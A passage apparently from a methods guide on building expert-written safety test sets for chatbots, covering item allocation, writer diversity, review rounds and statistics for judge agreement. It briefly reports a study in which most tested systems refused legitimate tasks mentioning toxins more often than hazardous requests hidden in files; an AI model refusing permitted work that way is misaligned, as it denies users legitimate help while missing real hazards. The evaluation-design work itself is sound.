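A team that can't run its own elicitation might use published estimates, such as those from Saeri and colleagues' survey of 272 experts. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as AI safety research or government AI policy, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The researchers recruited them through direct invitations, nominations by other participants, a public form and professional networks. They could track responses for the first two routes, where 163 of the 826 people they invited completed the survey.

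The Delphi study ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw everyone's ratings and anonymous reasons. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These five risks had the highest average severity if current practices continue:

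| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The experts thought cost-effective precautions would reduce the average severity of every risk by about 0.4 to 0.5 points. Even with these precautions, they gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

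These figures are hard to turn into numbers of items. The average severities are almost identical, so weighting by severity would give each of the five risks the same number of items, while weighting by the chance of catastrophe would give dangerous capabilities about 1.7 times as many as false information. Some of the risks also don't suit a test made of prompts. Competition between companies, for example, isn't something a chatbot does. The first and third risks overlap, since helping to design a weapon belongs under both.

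The figures are also imprecise. Suppose the organiser divides 300 items between two categories, weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) and false information (12.8%), in proportion to these chances. The first gets 186 items and the second 114. But the 95% confidence intervals run from 15.1% to 27.5% for the first and from 8.9% to 18.1% for the second. If we take opposite ends of the two intervals, the most extreme case, the first could get anywhere from 136 to 227 items.

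Besides the participants' lack of a track record, Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The specialists also rated their own subjects. When everybody could pick their three greatest concerns from the whole list, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was only twentieth by average severity. The study is most useful as a checklist of hazards a team might have overlooked. To decide how many items to write for each hazard, the team needs estimates of how often its own kind of chatbot causes that harm, which a survey about the whole of society can't provide.

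### Dividing the items among writers

Once the organiser has decided how many items each hazard gets, they match writers to hazards by field. A hazard may need writers from outside its obvious field. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* that important parts of a biological attack are not strictly biological, and that existing benchmarks don't represent the threat in enough detail. A set written only by microbiologists would probably leave those parts out. In that study, the experts who judged models' answers were a mix of microbiologists and specialists in biodefence and in the covert operations of terrorists and states.

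A sensible starting point is to divide the items on a hazard equally among the people who know it and passed the trial. Six trial items are too few to show which of two good writers is better. Weighting experts by performance has only a modest advantage even for estimates, and nobody seems to have tested whether it would help with writing.

In practice, the shares often drift apart because one person is fast and enthusiastic. A simple formula shows how much variety this costs. If each writer's share of the items is *s*, the set has as much variety of authorship as one with this many equal writers:

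effective number of writers = 1 / (the sum of *s*² over all writers)

Suppose one person writes half the items and ten others write 5% each. The squared shares add up to 0.5² + 10 × 0.05² = 0.275, so the eleven writers are equivalent to 1/0.275, or about 3.6, writers with equal shares. If the organiser caps each share at 20% and the ten others write 8% each, this effective number rises to about 9.6.

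Papers usually report how many people wrote items, but that number doesn't show how evenly they divided the work. If the 14 experts who wrote for Wintermute and colleagues contributed equally, each wrote seven or eight of the 107 items. If one expert wrote half the items and the other 13 split the rest equally, the group would be equivalent to about 3.7 equal contributors. A paper can report each writer's share, without names, in one line.

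Even with an overall cap, one person can write all the items for a hazard. If four people each write a quarter of the items, but each covers a different hazard, the effective number of writers is four for the whole set and one for each hazard. The organiser should therefore calculate it for each hazard as well. The same calculation with employers instead of people shows whether most of the items come from one laboratory or company.

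If only one person can write good items on a rare toxin, a 20% cap on each writer's share means either using weaker writers or including fewer items on that toxin. It may be better to let that specialist write most of the items and ask people from other fields to review them.

### Drafting and revising in rounds

The Great Barrier Reef study used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Experts make estimates alone, discuss them as a group, then revise them alone, and the organiser combines the revised estimates. Murray and colleagues use it to ask how likely each step of a cyberattack is to succeed if the attackers have an AI model of a given ability. For each question, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their percentage confidence that the truth lies in that range.

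The protocol combines the benefits of discussion with some protection against deference, because nobody has to agree in public. The evidence for it comes from estimates, but its rounds can be adapted to writing items:

- **Investigate.** Writers draft their items alone. Reviewers rate each one and give reasons before they talk to anybody.
- **Discuss.** Everyone sees the ratings and reasons without names, and the group talks about the items on which reviewers differ most.
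- **Estimate.** Each writer revises alone, and the reviewers rate the new version privately.
- **Aggregate.** The organiser counts the final ratings and keeps each item, drops it or sends it back.

For the flu sachet item, a reviewer might point out that some brands contain no paracetamol, so a chatbot could reasonably assume the user was safe. The writer could name a brand that does contain it, or change the rubric to reward a chatbot that asks which brand the user took. Having writers draft alone keeps more variety in the set, because they might all have written about flu sachets if they had started with a meeting.

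The last step needs a rule, because an organiser can't average two versions of a question. One option is the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975 for employment tests. Each reviewer says whether the item is essential to what the test is meant to measure. If *N* people review it and *n* call it essential, the ratio is

(*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

The content validity ratio is 1 if every reviewer calls an item essential, 0 if half do, and −1 if none do. When 8 of 10 reviewers call an item essential, the ratio is (8 − 5)/5, or 0.6. Ten reviewers who decided by tossing coins would reach 0.6 or more about 5% of the time, so 0.6 is a reasonable minimum for a panel of ten. With five reviewers, only a unanimous vote is as unlikely to happen by chance.

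Hegemann and colleagues used average ratings instead. They had seven experts rate 274 possible questions for their questionnaire from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant), and kept the 106 that averaged above 2.5. This method is more lenient. If four experts rate a question 4 and the other three rate it 1, the question averages 2.7 and stays in, but its content validity ratio is just 0.14 if only a rating of 4 counts as essential.

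Experts had approved those 106 questions, but only 13 remained in the final questionnaire after the researchers tested them on members of the public. The researchers cut most of the others because they didn't fit clearly into one of the questionnaire's two themes, which matters less for a safety set. But they cut a few for problems that would matter, such as three whose answers were too weakly related to the answers to the rest.

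Items score high on the ratio when most reviewers recognise them as important. This is a more serious weakness for safety sets than for questionnaires, because a new hazard may be familiar to only one reviewer. If someone who screens orders for synthetic DNA writes an item about a trick that customers use, nine virologists may not see why it matters. The organiser should let the writer explain such an item in the discussion round before the final vote, and could reserve a few places for items that one specialist defends and nobody can show to be wrong.

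A vote on relevance also doesn't check the rubric. To write and check rubrics, Meiklejohn and colleagues used pairs of experts from a team of six, each with more than ten years in the field. One expert drafted the factual criteria for a question, giving each between one and five points, and a second expert on the same topic checked them. The second expert often did further research, and the pair often made extensive changes. The first expert then used the rubric to score a real chatbot answer, and a second expert checked the scoring. Scoring a real answer is useful because it shows where a rubric is vague. But the second expert worked with the first instead of writing a separate rubric, so the finished rubric doesn't show how much two experts working independently would have differed.

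### From candidates to a finished set

Some teams write roughly as many items as they need, while others collect many more and discard most of them. Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, gathering more than 7,000 candidates for a set about bacterial threats from a web-based prompt generation process, red-teaming, and existing benchmarks. They linked each candidate to a hierarchy of categories, elements, tasks and queries from an earlier stage of the project, which makes tasks without items easy to spot.

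They then removed duplicates, checked which candidates could reveal uplift, and applied general quality controls. Uplift here means how much more a model helps with a task than another source of information, such as a search engine. If an ordinary search gives the same answer, the item is a poor measure of the danger the model adds. These steps left 1,010 items, about one in seven of the candidates.

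This approach moves much of the influence from the writers to the people who filter the items. If two reviewers decide which 6,000 candidates to discard, their idea of a serious threat shapes the set more than any single writer's does. The organiser should therefore record who rejected each item and why, and limit each reviewer's share of the decisions as well. Items from older benchmarks also reflect choices made by people who were never on the panel.

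Marshall and colleagues had 15 experts with PhDs write every prompt by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and needed the reviewers' consensus. The team then checked how well the approved prompts covered its list of themes and types of organism, and had experts write more to fill the gaps. It makes sense to check coverage after review, because reviewers may reject most of the prompts on one theme.

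The team also varied how direct, long and formal the prompts were, so that a model couldn't do well just by reacting to alarming words. In the set by Wintermute and colleagues, the writers hid the hazards in attached files and avoided obvious warning words, while many of the legitimate tasks mentioned toxins or pathogens. Most of the systems tested refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous ones. This is a real weakness in the systems, but the size of the gap depends on how the writers worded the two groups of tasks.

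### Removing one writer at a time

After running the models, the organiser can check how much the results depend on any one writer by recalculating the scores without each writer's items in turn. Suppose one writer contributed 80 of a set's 200 items and three others contributed 40 each. Model A fails 32 of the first writer's items and 4 of each of the others'. Model B fails 12 of the first writer's items and 8 of each of the others'.

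| Items included | Model A's failure rate | Model B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 22% | 18% |
| Without the first writer's 80 | 10% | 20% |
| Without any one other writer's 40 | 25% | 17.5% |

Model B looks safer on the full set, but model A looks much safer when the first writer's items are removed, so the ranking depends on one writer. A failure rate of around 20% on 120 items can easily be off by four percentage points by chance, but a reversal this large needs an explanation.

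The first writer's items may still be good. The writer may have found a weakness in model A that the others missed, or may be the only one who wrote about a particular hazard, in which case removing the items also removes that hazard from the set. To find out, the organiser can ask a different writer for twenty new items on the same hazard without showing them the old ones. If model A fails many of those too, the weakness is probably real. If it passes nearly all of them, its earlier failures may have been caused by something in the first writer's style, and the organiser should report the ranking as uncertain.

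## Checking reliability when there is no answer key

An organiser without a list of correct harm verdicts can still check whether each judge is consistent and how far the judges agree with one another. The pattern of agreement can also give a rough estimate of how much each judge knows, although a judge who is alone in being right can receive a low estimate.

### Hidden repeats

The easiest check is to show a judge some of the same answers again, without saying so, and count the changed verdicts. If each answer has one correct verdict, a judge who changes a yes-or-no verdict must have been wrong on one of the two occasions. A judge who changes 20% of verdicts can therefore be right at most 90% of the time. A small number of repeats gives only a rough estimate. If a toxicologist changes 4 of 20 verdicts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%.

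Having judges rate the same items twice is a useful check only if they don't remember their first answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators compared pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Different annotators agreed less well, with correlations of 0.69 on form and 0.45 on meaning.

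Annotators usually agree with their own earlier labels more than with other people's. For *ToxiFrench* (2025), a set of French comments labelled for toxicity, the main annotator relabelled 500 comments and gave the same label 97–98% of the time. A second annotator agreed with the first about 90% of the time. Agreement is much lower on harder tasks. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators identified social influence techniques in texts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.44 against their own earlier labels and about 0.32 against each other's. Experts were more consistent with themselves (0.51) than non-experts were (0.39).

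Some of those label changes may have been improvements, because the annotators labelled the texts once before the main round of work and once after it, and may have learned something in between. An organiser who wants to measure carelessness should finish training the annotators before showing them any of the repeated items.

Repeating a judgment can also show which part of it is unstable. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story. Months later, the reader divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. A safety judge might likewise pick out the same dangerous sentence twice but call it bad medical advice the first time and encouragement of self-harm the second. The organiser should count changes in which text the judge picks out separately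 from changes in how the judge labels it.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses ways to monitor paid annotators and finds that comparing an annotator's repeated answers to the same question often works better than comparing them with an expert's, particularly on questions that split people almost evenly. On such questions, a careful annotator will often disagree with the expert. But repeating questions can't reveal a mistake that an annotator makes every time, such as calling every answer harmless.

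### Consistency and discrimination

The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio accounts for judges who give every item the same rating. It divides discrimination (how much a judge's ratings differ between items) by inconsistency (how much they differ when the same item is repeated). In *Criteria for performance evaluation*, Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) measure discrimination as the variance of the judge's average ratings across items, multiplied by the number of times the judge rated each item. They measure inconsistency as the average variance among repeated ratings of the same item.

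Suppose three judges each rate the harm in four chatbot answers twice, from 1 to 10:

| Judge | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1, 2 | 4, 4 | 6, 7 | 9, 9 | 20.8 | 0.25 | 83 |
| Erratic | 1, 5 | 6, 3 | 4, 8 | 9, 6 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 1.2 |
| Undiscriminating | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 8, 9 | 8, 8 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 |

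The undiscriminating judge looks excellent on repeats alone, but has a ratio of about 1, which is roughly what random ratings would produce.

Weiss and colleagues tested the ratio on tasks with known answers. They ranked 20 students doing mental arithmetic by the ratio and by accuracy, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.46. For 12 golfers putting towards a target, the correlation was 0.68. The ratio therefore reflects skill, but too loosely to rank people finely. A judge who consistently rated long answers as more harmful than short ones could also get a high ratio without assessing harm at all.

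In both experiments, closeness to the group's average response correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.70 and 0.89). That is a good reason to also measure agreement, at least on tasks most of the group can do.

### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but can flatter the judges, because two people who both call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

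alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

To find the disagreement expected by chance, the organiser pools all the verdicts and works out how often two drawn at random would differ. Alpha also works with more than two judges, missing verdicts and rating scales. In each row below, two judges give verdicts on 100 answers:

| Situation | Both say harmful | Only judge 1 does | Only judge 2 does | Neither does | Agreement | Alpha |
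|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is common | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Harm is rare | 5 | 10 | 10 | 75 | 80% | 0.22 |
| Judge 1 is stricter | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 80% | 0.60 |

If raters disagree on 20% of items, alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.50, or 0.60, when harm is common, because random verdicts would differ about half the time. When harm is rare, random verdicts would differ only about 26% of the time, so the same 20% disagreement gives an alpha of about 0.23.

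Some researchers think alpha is too harsh when one verdict is rare, so they use a statistic called AC1, which assumes less agreement by chance. AC1 is 0.73 for the rare-harm row. An organiser could choose whichever statistic looks better, so it helps to report the counts too. The two judges agreed on only five of the 25 answers that at least one of them called harmful, which is probably the most important figure for a safety set.

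The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is often used for numerical ratings. It estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between judges and random error.

The usual thresholds for reliability are conventions, and they conflict. Krippendorff recommends relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.80. For the ICC, *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of repaired heel fractures, uses Cicchetti's scale, on which values below 0.40 are poor, 0.60 to 0.74 good and 0.75 or more excellent. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses Koo and Li's stricter scale, on which values below 0.5 are poor and only those above 0.9 are excellent. An ICC of 0.70 is therefore "good" on Cicchetti's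 scale but "moderate" on Koo and Li's.

The ICC also depends on whether it is for one judge's ratings or the panel's average. If a single judge's ICC is 0.40, the ICC for the average of three such judges is about 0.67. Papers should state which version they used.

Labels for harmful language often fall short of Krippendorff's standard. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a set of toxicity labels, reports an alpha of 0.56 after three rounds of training, and cites values from 0.46 to 0.64 for earlier sets. Expert judges can agree even less. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists' ratings had ICCs of only 0.09 to 0.30. An organiser can see from a low value that the judges differ, but not why.

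### Strict judges and erratic judges

Alpha is the same in the first and third rows of the table above, but the judges disagree in different ways. In the third row, judge 1 flags everything judge 2 flags plus twenty more answers, so the two could probably agree once they settled on a common threshold for harm. In the first row, each judge flags ten answers that the other doesn't, and a common threshold wouldn't fix that.

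For numerical ratings, the organiser can separate these problems by calculating the ICC in two ways. The version for absolute agreement counts a steady difference in strictness as disagreement. The version for consistency ignores it. Suppose two colleagues rate the same six answers as a reference judge, and each differs from that judge by exactly two points every time:

| Judge | Ratings | Absolute agreement with the reference | Consistency with the reference |
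|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | | |
| Strict | 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Erratic | 4, 1, 6, 4, 9, 6 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The absolute figures are similar, but the consistency figures differ widely. The organiser can correct the strict judge's ratings by subtracting two points, but no fixed adjustment would correct the erratic judge's.

With yes-or-no verdicts, the organiser can start by comparing how often each person says "harmful". *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) describes a team whose agreement fell sharply when a new annotator joined. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, while two experienced colleagues found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Even if all three had ranked the items identically, the newcomer would have disagreed with the two colleagues on at least 37% and 42% of items, respectively. The reported AC1 values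 of 0.08 and 0.11 imply disagreement of about 45%, so a lower threshold for labelling an item as stigma could explain most of it. The experienced pair might have been too lenient, so the newcomer may not have been wrong.

### Estimating error rates without the truth

Dawid and Skene's model goes further and estimates each judge's errors separately for harmful and harmless items. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, designed it for medical records, where several observers may record different things about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. For a safety panel, the calculation runs like this:

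1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate how often each judge says "harmful" when the item is harmful, and how often when it isn't.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the model estimates that 20% of answers are harmful. A strict nurse flags 95% of the harmful answers and 40% of the harmless ones, while a lenient pharmacist flags 60% and 2%. If only the nurse flags an answer, the probability that it is harmful is about 19%. If only the pharmacist flags it, the probability is about 38%, because the pharmacist rarely flags harmless answers. Both judges remain useful once the model accounts for their thresholds.

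*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested the model on simulated annotators. With five experts and seven mediocre annotators, three of whom labelled each item, the model recovered 88.7% of the true labels, compared with 85.4% for a majority vote. Its lead grew to 8.7–10.8 points when error rates depended on the true category and two of the twelve annotators did worse than chance. These simulations had 1,500 items with known true labels, and the annotators made their mistakes independently. A safety panel may have far fewer items, and colleagues with the same training may make the same mistakes, which the model would count as separate evidence for a wrong answer.

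Later models change the assumptions. GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes as an extension of Dawid and Skene's model, also estimates each item's difficulty. MACE, a model for finding spammers, assumes that each annotator either gives the true label or produces noise, as *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) explains. MACE therefore can't account for a careful judge who has a different view of harm.

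### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists faced the same problem when they asked members of a culture about it without knowing the right answers. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) reasoned that people who know a subject will agree about it more than people who are guessing. They defined a person's competence as the probability of knowing the answer to a question. They assumed that people who don't know the answer guess, and that guesses on yes-or-no questions are right half the time.

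If two people have competences *D*₁ and *D*₂, both know the answer with probability *D*₁*D*₂, and then they always agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they agree half the time. Their expected rate of agreement, *M*, is therefore

*M* = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/2

Rearranging this gives *D*₁*D*₂ = 2*M* − 1, which is the agreement corrected for guessing. Suppose a nurse, a pharmacist and a toxicologist answer the same yes-or-no items:

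| Pair | Raw agreement | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse and pharmacist | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Nurse and toxicologist | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Pharmacist and toxicologist | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Each corrected figure is the product of two experts' competences. Multiplying the nurse's two figures and dividing by the third gives the square of the nurse's competence: 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81. The nurse's competence is therefore 0.9, the pharmacist's is 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8, and the toxicologist's is 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6.

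The organiser can then use these competences to weigh the verdicts. Allowing for lucky guesses, the three should be right 95%, 90% and 80% of the time. If the nurse calls an answer harmful and the other two call it harmless, the nurse's verdict gives odds of 19 to 1 for harmful, and the other two together give odds of 9 × 4, or 36, to 1 for harmless. Combining these gives odds of 36 to 19 for the majority verdict. That is a probability of only about 65%, so the organiser might send the item for another review.

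These competence estimates look more precise than they are. If the three had judged only 40 items, each would typically be off by 0.11 to 0.14, and the organiser couldn't tell whether the nurse really knew more than the pharmacist.

Romney and colleagues checked the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. The competences estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores. The method also recovered the right answer to 39 of the questions, missing only one about the star of the film *Spartacus* that most of the students got wrong. With only four students, two strong and two weak, it still recovered 37 answers.

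The method needs at least nine people to classify 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence if their average competence is 0.7, and 23 if it is 0.5. These calculated minimums are encouraging for small panels, but they assume that people answer independently and that the questions are about equally difficult.

The simple version also assumes that guesses split evenly between yes and no. Suppose three inattentive judges each pick 90% of the answers at random and mark them harmless. Any two will agree on about 82% of the answers, which becomes 0.64 after the correction. All three then get an estimated competence of 0.8, although they were only guessing. Romney and colleagues point out that measuring agreement by covariance avoids this problem. An organiser should use the covariance version whenever one verdict is much more common than the other.

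### Whether there is one shared answer

All of these models except the plain agreement statistics assume that each item has one correct answer for everybody. Romney and colleagues test this by putting the corrected agreement between every pair of judges into a table and calculating the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the agreement each underlying pattern accounts for. If all the judges are drawing on the same answers, the first eigenvalue should be several times the second, and every judge should be positively related to the first pattern.

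The students passed easily, with a first eigenvalue of 13.95 and a second of 2.71. In a study of beliefs about 27 diseases in Guatemala, 24 people said which diseases were contagious, and the first pattern accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%. When people said which diseases needed hot or cold remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people were negatively related to the first pattern. Romney and colleagues concluded that there was no shared set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies, so there were no competences to estimate.

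An organiser with three judges can't use this test, because calculating the three competences uses up all three rates of agreement and leaves no data to check the fit. A larger panel can pass the test even when a minority applies different standards. Suppose eight of ten psychiatrists belong to one school and two to another, the schools disagree on 30% of items, and everybody applies their own school's standards perfectly. The first eigenvalue would be more than five times the second, so the panel would pass. The eight would get competences of almost 1, and the other two about 0.45.

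*Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) proposes an alternative to the eigenvalue test. Whichever test the organiser uses, the table of agreement is also worth reading directly. In this example, the two psychiatrists with low scores agree with each other every time, which erratic judges wouldn't do.

### The penalty for disagreeing with the majority

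The main objection to these methods is that they reward conformity. A toxicologist who alone knows about a newly discovered drug interaction will look less competent than colleagues who share the old belief. The problem is worse for harm verdicts, where a minority may disagree because it has different values, not because it is mistaken.

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreement-based methods can remove bad judges without removing dissenters. One of their two datasets was DICES-350, in which 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. The dataset's creators had already classed 19 of these people as spammers. Fleisig and colleagues scored everyone with MACE, average Cohen's kappa and another method called CrowdTruth, then removed the lowest scorers.

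The methods for removing spammers worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of raters. When they removed more, they discarded people who disagreed, which moved the average ratings further from those of the genuine raters. Most spammers were hard to distinguish from other raters, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer instead of answering at random. A rater who always gives the most common answer often agrees with others, so agreement is a poor way to catch them, and the discrimination ratio should do better. These raters weren't specialists, and the spam labels may contain errors, but an organiser has even less reason to drop experts for disagreeing than to drop raters like these.

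*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate answer key for each group of annotators. Its simulation had 150 annotators, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority that disagreed with the majority on some items. Older methods, including Dawid and Skene's model and MACE, recovered fewer of the minority's answers as the number of divisive items rose. MACE's estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.58 with the true values, compared with 0.81 for NUTMEG's.

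The simulation favours NUTMEG because each group has exactly one answer key, as the model assumes. On real data, NUTMEG helped predict politeness ratings but made no significant difference for offensiveness. It also needs many annotators. With five labels per item, it recovered 92% of the answers of a minority making up 30% of annotators. For a 10% minority, which would be one person on a panel of ten experts, it would have needed more than 15 labels per item.

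### When one judge stands out

For a panel of that size, it is more practical to combine the simpler checks and then find out why a judge differs:

| On repeated items | Compared with the other judges | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often changes verdicts | Agrees with nobody consistently | Carelessness, or a vague rubric | See whether others also change their verdicts on those items |
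| Rarely changes verdicts | Flags more items but ranks them similarly | A stricter threshold | Discuss where harm begins |
| Gives nearly everything the same rating | May agree with others quite often | Inattention, or a scale that doesn't suit the items | Check the discrimination ratio |
| Rarely changes verdicts | Agrees closely with a few colleagues | A minority school | Keep the group's verdicts separate |
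| Rarely changes verdicts | Agrees with nobody | A repeated mistake, or knowledge that the others lack | Ask for reasons and check the facts |

Raters' reasons can show whether a disagreement comes from a mistake or a different standard, which agreement statistics alone can't do. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that some DICES raters had misread the task and judged the whole conversation instead of only the chatbot's final response. Others called a response unsafe because the chatbot had changed the subject without clearly refusing. Clearer instructions would help the raters who misread the task, but those who wanted a clear refusal were applying a standard that the organiser should take seriously. The organiser should also ask some of the majority for reasons, because asking only dissenters suggests that they have made a mistake, and the majority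 may have misread something too.

If the reasons don't settle a disagreement, the organiser can ask an adjudicator, such as a specialist from outside the panel. Walter and Irwig warn against assuming that a senior clinician is always right, because this distorts everyone else's estimated error rates. Suppose a senior doctor is right 90% of the time, a junior is right 95% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 86% of yes-or-no items, so if the organiser treats the senior's verdicts as the truth, the junior will appear to be right only 86% of the time. Adjudicators should therefore see the arguments without names and explain their decisions, and the organiser should keep the original verdicts.

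A few items with known answers, like the seed questions that organisers use to score estimates, give some protection against a mistaken majority. Fleisig and colleagues also recommend unambiguous test questions. If the lone toxicologist gets nine of ten hidden questions about doses right, the organiser has good reason to look up the drug interaction before overruling them. Guessing would produce a score that good only about 1% of the time.

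## Finding out why experts disagree about harm

Reviewers can settle a disagreement about a drug interaction by looking it up, but not one about whether a chatbot should remind a suicidal user that it isn't a doctor. An organiser needs to know which kind of disagreement reviewers are having, because clearer instructions or better data will resolve only some of them.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

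Jafari and colleagues examined one panel's disagreements in detail. They wrote messages from imaginary users with mental health problems, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four models answered 90 messages each. The messages covered ten risks, such as encouraging suicide, going along with delusions, and punishing behaviour linked to ADHD.

Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales, practising on other answers and discussing where they differed. Working alone, they then rated all 360 answers on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written each one.

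| Factor | ICC for one rater | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

All of these figures are poor. Even the average of the three psychiatrists' ratings had an ICC of only 0.22 to 0.56, depending on the factor.

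The boundaries factor covers how clearly an answer states the chatbot's limits and recommends professional help. One psychiatrist, rater C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while rater A gave 3s, 4s and 5s. The negative alpha means the raters disagreed more than chance would predict, but not that they ranked the answers in opposite orders. For example, if one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, neither has ranked any answer above another. Alpha is still about −1, because their ratings always differ, while two ratings drawn at random from the pool differ only half the time.

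Rater A was the most lenient overall, averaging 4.19 across all factors, compared with 3.76 for rater B and 3.64 for rater C. A rated higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. But C gave the highest average for severity (4.73), and on the harm scales a 5 means no foreseeable harm. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as C seeing the most harm, which contradicts their own rubric. If C followed the rubric, C thought the answers were unlikely to hurt anyone but poor at showing empathy and stating their limits.

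The harm ratings also help explain the low ICCs. All three psychiatrists rated most answers towards the safe end of the scale, and the ICC falls when answers differ little from one another.

The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide than about ADHD. Their ratings were on average 0.60 points from the group's mean for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations drew slightly more disagreement than those about suicide. Jafari and colleagues suggest that clinicians tolerate different amounts of risk and differ on how directive a chatbot should be. That is plausible, but the gap between suicide and ADHD is only 0.14 points. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty, and more often for a pair picked from near the ends of a list of ten.

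In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three outlooks:

- **Safety first.** Rater A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and mostly passed answers that avoided this.
- **Keeping the person engaged.** Rater B thought a safe answer could still fail if it was so cold that the user closed the chat and never sought help.
- **Cultural context.** Rater C thought that an answer could suit one community and be wrong for another. Because a chatbot can't know who is reading, C gave high marks for boundaries only if it explicitly said that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if it didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help.

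Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects clinical philosophies that more training or discussion can't reconcile. They doubt that an adjudicator would help either, because discussion may only produce conformity. Their evidence doesn't establish this. With three raters and three outlooks, the study can't separate the effect of an outlook from the habits of the person who holds it. All three trained in the United States. Each rated every answer once, so the study can't show how often they would have changed their own ratings. The interviewers also asked them to explain ratings they had already given, and people can often find a coherent reason after the fact. Jafari and colleagues call the study an existence proof and ask others to repeat it with more panels.

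The boundaries scale also has a flaw that may account for part of the gap. An answer scores 2 if it has "no disclaimer" and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. It scores 4 if it clearly states the chatbot's role and recommends seeing a professional when needed. An answer that recommends a therapist, makes no diagnosis and never mentions that the chatbot is an AI fits neither description. A rater who cares most about the disclaimer will give it a 2, and one who cares most about the referral will give it a 4.

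### Panels that agreed

Clinicians agreed much more on a similar subject in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026). Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, some of whom were at risk of suicide, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Their alpha was 0.77, and they were unanimous on about three quarters of the 450 ratings (five per conversation).

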